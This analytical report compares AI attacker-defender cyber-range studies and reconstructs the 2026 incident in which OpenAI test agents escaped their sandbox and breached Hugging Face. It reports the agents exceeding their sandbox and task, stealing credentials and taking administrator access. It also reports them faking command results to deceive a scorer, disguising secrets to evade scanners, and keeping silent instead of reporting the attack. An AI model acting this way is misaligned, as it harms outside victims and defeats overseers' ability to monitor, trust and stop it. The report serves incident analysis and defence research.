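When the defender is a language model, two runs can differ even after a perfect reset, so testers have to repeat the contest, as they do when they test agents alone. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* recommends statistical evaluation rather than single runs, but it reports only one run for each type of defender on the two larger ranges. Results from the enterprise range show how much runs can vary. With Opus 4.6 defending, one attacker took about four and a half hours to steal the account secrets. In the follow-up, another attacker had control of the whole account system in 84 minutes.

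### Comparing the three studies

| | *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | *Synthetic APTs* | Prinos and Brush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks against a defence | One per condition on the larger ranges | 20 | 20 |
| Attacker | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | NodeZero |
| Defender | Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini | Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini | Microsoft Defender XDR, with settings chosen by AI agents |
| Undefended comparison | Yes, but with unequal running times | Only from the earlier study | No |
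| Told to be stealthy | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Product of the researchers' employer | alias2-mini | alias2-mini | NodeZero |

All three research teams include people with a commercial interest in the results. Alias Robotics markets alias2-mini as a defender, although both of the company's papers declare no competing interests. Its promotional article praises the model for matching Opus 4.6 on the smaller networks but omits the enterprise range, where the attacker took over as many computers as it had without a defender. The papers describe that failure in detail, including the lockout. Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which makes NodeZero and benefits if attacks get past a leading EDR product. But they also report that the EDR product stopped NodeZero almost completely in several early runs. These commercial interests are more a reason to want independent tests than to dismiss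 the data.

The two studies with AI defenders aren't independent of each other either, since they share researchers, networks and an attacking model. The follow-up includes a preliminary check with different agent software and a different network, but it tested how well the agents imitated hacking groups, not how well anyone defended against them. None of the three studies put a human security team on the network. A defended version of one of AISI's ranges would be valuable, because AISI sells neither attack nor defence software and already has undefended results for many models.

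The age of the attacking model also limits how far the results apply to current systems. On the two larger ranges, Opus 4.6 got its first foothold through default, reused or exposed passwords and never through a software flaw, so changing passwords in advance was an effective defence. That defence might be much less effective against GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the hardened Zero Energy network through its own research. In sessions longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 also began to lose track of passwords it had found and rescan computers, which would have made it easier to detect the longer a defender delayed it.

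Defenders can use better models too, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* argues that tests with AI defenders will stay difficult because both sides improve together. The researchers used only one attacking model against defenders, so they didn't test this. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points for investigating recorded attacks in tests by Kassianik and colleagues, which is some evidence that newer models are also good at defense, though a recorded attacker can't react. But the two sides may not improve at the same rate. The worst mistakes on the enterprise range were oversights such as a forgotten default password, and a defender has to find all of these because an attacker needs only one.

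## What happened on real networks

Real networks have customers, forgotten servers and staff who are away at weekends, so tests and incidents there can show what defenders notice in practice and how they respond. But nobody can rerun an incident without the defenders to see what difference they made.

### An authorised test at a university

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues compared AI agents with ten professional penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in systems by breaking into them with the owner's permission. The agents and professionals all worked on a large research university's live computer science network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers gave each professional a student-level account and asked for at least ten hours of work.

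The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, uses a supervising model that directs up to eight others at a time. The better of its two versions came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It reported 11 weaknesses, of which 9 were real.

The study also shows that a static benchmark can be a poor predictor of performance on a real network. On Cybench, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 48.6% of tasks when it ran in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a simpler harness, a gap Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. Each score comes from a single run, so the ratio is rough. CyAgent stopped in under two hours, while ARTEMIS was built to keep working, and defenders played no part in the difference.

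The network had defenders. A researcher watched the agents at all times and could end a session, and a member of the university's IT department monitored the logs. Some systems also had intrusion detection and EDR software. However, the IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked, so the agents and the professionals faced monitoring without incident response. The scoring added up points for the difficulty and severity of each weakness and didn't penalise alerts.

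This was a sensible way to protect a network that people were using, and it treated people and agents alike. But it means ARTEMIS's second place is evidence of skill at finding weaknesses, not of stealth or of adapting to responders. The approvals could still provide evidence about stealth, because each marks a moment when a real intrusion might have ended. If the researchers published the time of each participant's first flagged action, readers could see how many of the 9 real findings came before it, and whether the agent attracted attention sooner than the professionals.

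### From a test environment into Hugging Face

The best-documented incident is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had authorised the intrusion or warned the defenders. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a program to recover a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet, and got their software from Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI's research network.

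Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages on the package server, and from July 8 some of them exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model.

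On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face users' working login credentials exposed online. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11, a malicious dataset caused one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal its own credentials. By 16:07 an agent could run commands on a server, and less than 13 hours later agents had administrator-level access to several server clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

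Accounts of the motive differ slightly. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the agent carried out the whole intrusion to cheat the evaluation, because it thought the company might host reference solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that a later correction softened the public claims about answer keys. On either account, the agents were seeking information for a test and had no need to stay on Hugging Face's network once they had it. An escaping system that needed somewhere to run would have a much stronger reason to stay.

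### Two and a half days inside

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses language models to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security data, and that a combination of signals exposed the attack. The disclosure, dated Thursday, July 16, places the detection "earlier this week". Taken literally, that means Sunday or Monday, 19 to 58 hours after the first server revealed its credentials.

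The total duration is clearer. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company's estimate that the agents were inside for roughly two and a half days. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, puts the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on Monday, July 13, after the security team had cut network access. Time to detection and response delay therefore totaled less than 58 hours.

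It isn't clear how much of the delay was slow detection, which better alerts would fix, and how much was slow response, which requires people on call. One of Hugging Face's remedies was to change its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that slow response was at least part of the problem. The agents had needed less than 13 hours to spread from one server to several clusters, and would have got that far before Monday even at half the speed.

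The attack was also noisy. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. If each action had the same independent chance of exposing the attack, that chance would have to be about 1 in 25,000 for the agents to have even odds of going unnoticed throughout. Some actions are much more visible than others, but a swarm that acts this often can't rely on stealth for long. The agents gained most of their access before anyone removed them, so speed and the weekend probably helped them more than stealth did.

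When Hugging Face investigated, it first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models, whose safeguards unexpectedly blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. Experiments with AI defenders would miss the problem of blocked requests if they ran the defending model without its usual safeguards.

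### What ended the attack

The defenders were only partly responsible for ending the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but it thinks an outside process probably killed them, because none of them had discussed running out of budget at that time. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

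This makes the case weak evidence about adaptation. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their stolen credentials no longer worked. One got an error message, assumed that the service was overloaded or under maintenance, and decided to wait for it to recover. Another told the others that its credential had stopped working. These agents showed little sign of adapting to being caught, and at least one apparently didn't realise that it had been. But the coordinators had gone, and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer, so the remaining agents may have had little reason to try to regain access.

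Events at OpenAI provide better evidence. OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the package server. On July 5 and 6, it replaced the server with a fresh copy, removed the shared credential the agents had abused and blocked the vulnerable routes. It let cybersecurity tests resume on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, an agent reached the public internet through the new server, less than 47 hours after it came online.

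The tests had started afresh, so these weren't the same agents recovering from a setback. But OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training while agents could use the earlier message board and reach the internet. Wiping the server deleted the messages but couldn't remove habits that training had already reinforced, so the attackers as well as the defenders carried something over from one round to the next.

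The agents also left behind material that later agents could use to regain access, so no single agent had to keep running throughout. On July 13, agents took over the rebuilt package server and stole the key it used to sign its access tokens. Six days later, agents running a different internal model found that key material in a part of the server that anyone could read, and used it to give themselves administrator access again.

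### Three alerts at OpenAI

On June 27, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the company's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package server to communicate and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this and other signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

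The decision is easier to understand because the scanning came from a hacking test, which is supposed to produce suspicious activity. An alert from such a test is weaker evidence of a real attack than the same alert from an accountant's laptop. The agents benefited from this cover without having arranged it. An AI system that tried to escape from a developer's cybersecurity tests would have the same advantage without having to be stealthy.

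The second alert came on July 5, after the agents had inadvertently crashed the package server by sending so many messages and requests. Responders discovered only then that agents had held administrator access since June 26, about nine days. A smaller or quieter group might have kept its access for longer.

The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and broke out of their container onto the underlying machine. They also created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took slightly less than five and a half hours, so an attacker that fast would have had time to finish.

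The table separates three dates that news reports often merge.

| Intrusion | First known date | Detection | Attribution to OpenAI's agents | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package server, first takeover | June 26 | June 27 (scanning), July 5 (takeover) | June 27 for the scanning | August, in detail |
| Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 13 | July 20 | July 16 (the attack), July 21 (who was behind it) |
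| Package server, second takeover | July 13 | July 19 | July 19 | August, in detail |

Attribution was quick when OpenAI could check its own test records, but Hugging Face had no such records. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model the system was using. OpenAI publicly named its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its data. The companies made the connection on July 20, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had taken the same credentials.

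Attribution also identifies who can shut an agent down. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its network, but it couldn't stop them because they were running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could stop them once it knew. If the agents had been running on rented or stolen machines, the victim would have had to find those machines first, and there might have been no company willing to help.

### Hiding from the scorer, rarely from people

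METR looked for signs of concealment in about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained clear evidence of faked command results. The examples METR found were small, obvious trials of the technique, and the transcripts still showed the steps the agents had to take to set it up.

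This effort was aimed at the automatic scorer. The agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

In effect, this error accidentally tested how the agents respond to incentives. They believed that an observer would read their actions and take away their success, and they worked hard to deceive it. They seldom reasoned about evading people, who could have ended the operation. This fits the suggestion that agents are noisy in undefended tests partly because they have no reason to be quiet. Because the observer they tried hardest to deceive didn't exist, their efforts don't show that they would have succeeded in deceiving people.

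The agents often tried to get around automated security checks. For example, when a scanner rejected a file because it contained a secret, an agent looked for a way to disguise the secret. METR describes these efforts as short-sighted because the agents dealt with whatever blocked their next step and didn't plan to stay hidden.

Its strongest examples of deceiving people are modest. One agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-sounding title and description. To request access to a dataset, another used the stolen account that looked most established. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent behaved somewhat cautiously and "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's first disclosure mentioned separating real damage from "decoy activity", which would suggest deliberate misdirection, but METR found little reasoning about misdirection.

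OpenAI's and METR's accounts of the tampering are hard to reconcile. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both could be right if the monitors use a different record from the one METR received. The discrepancy should be resolved, because a monitor that reads commands and results can't be more reliable than its record of them.

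METR's findings also have limits. The transcripts were so long that its researchers left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Very skilful tampering might also leave no trace in a transcript. METR considers this unlikely because it would then expect to see some intermediate cases, and it found none.

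The agents were more consistent in staying silent than in being deceptive. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a person about the attack, and none of those agents did, so a company can't count on one agent to report another. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part for that reason, but more than 90% of those already active on the message board joined in.

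### Other incidents in 2025 and 2026

Most of the other known cases were discovered later. On June 18, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later. Agents also breached outside systems during tests by Anthropic and Google. Anthropic discovered its cases only when it reviewed old transcripts in July.

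These delays are weak evidence of how stealthy the agents were, because an intruder can go unnoticed for months either through skill or because nobody is looking. If Anthropic or OpenAI published the alerts that each target recorded at the time, readers could tell whether the agents had avoided detection or someone had ignored the warnings.

AISI had a similar problem during its own cybersecurity tests, where agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet across 122 runs. Dubach reports that OpenAI has said this incident and one involving Irregular were both separate from the Hugging Face attack. In one of AISI's cases, an agent offered malicious code to a software project, but the attempt failed because the project's maintainer read the code and rejected it. SWE-bench leaves out this kind of review. One rejection can't show how often maintainers would catch such code.

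In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, by contrast, people chose the targets and directed Claude to attack them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September by monitoring how customers used its service, and it banned the accounts involved. The attackers depended on a company that could read their agent's work and cut it off. An escaped system with its own copy of the weights wouldn't depend on such a company. The case shows what an agent can do with human help, but it provides no evidence that an agent would hide or keep itself running without being told to.

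### Cases that nobody found

All of these incidents are known because somebody noticed them, so they can't show how often agents go undetected. They also make detection look faster than it is. Suppose defenders notice half of all intrusions after two days and the other half after 200 days. Someone who collects cases one month after the intrusions will find only the first half and conclude that detection takes two days, when the average is actually 101 days.

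The sample also has a bias in the opposite direction. Developers and testing institutes record nearly everything their agents do, so they can discover an intrusion long after the target has missed it. The known cases therefore include some that would have stayed hidden if the agent had been run by a criminal or had no operator. These records make accidents during testing much easier to find than deliberate attacks, which may be why such accidents make up most of the list.

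The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face are closer to one observation than to 700, because they shared a message board, a few stolen credentials and mostly the same model. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that agents attacked systems outside their task less than 1% as often when they ran with the software and instructions of its released coding agent. This makes such an incident less likely in ordinary use, but doesn't help defenders notice one.

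One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last. Later agents could be harder to catch, since these ones weren't trying very hard to hide from people. But Irregular's flat evasion scores are a reason to doubt that agents will improve at hiding as fast as they improve at breaking in. The incidents can't settle this, because none of them involved an agent known to have made hiding from people its main concern.

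### Shutdown and self-sustaining operation

None of these cases shows self-sustaining operation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computing power OpenAI provided and paid for, and they lasted only as long as their test runs. They broke into a sandbox a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, and used it to reach the internet and run commands, but there is no sign that they moved the model there. A small program they installed on Hugging Face's servers fetched new instructions every five seconds, so it would have had nothing to do once the agents stopped sending them.

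Some of what the agents did would still be useful to a system trying to keep running. They created hidden administrator accounts, obtained access tokens valid for a year, and stored files on an outside service. METR also found that agents whose runs were about to end passed their notes to others with more budget left, which preserved their work but did not extend their own runs. In some cases, agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the rest. This is very different from avoiding shutdown, but a group whose members sacrifice themselves for a shared goal could be harder to stop than a single agent that protects itself.

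OpenAI took ten days to find every running copy of the models on its own computers, even with full access to its own records. It began stopping the tests on July 19, and by July 23 it believed it had shut down all work involving this family of models. On July 29 it found another saved version still in light use and shut that down too. Nobody reported resistance to the shutdown, and the models made no known attempt to stay hidden.
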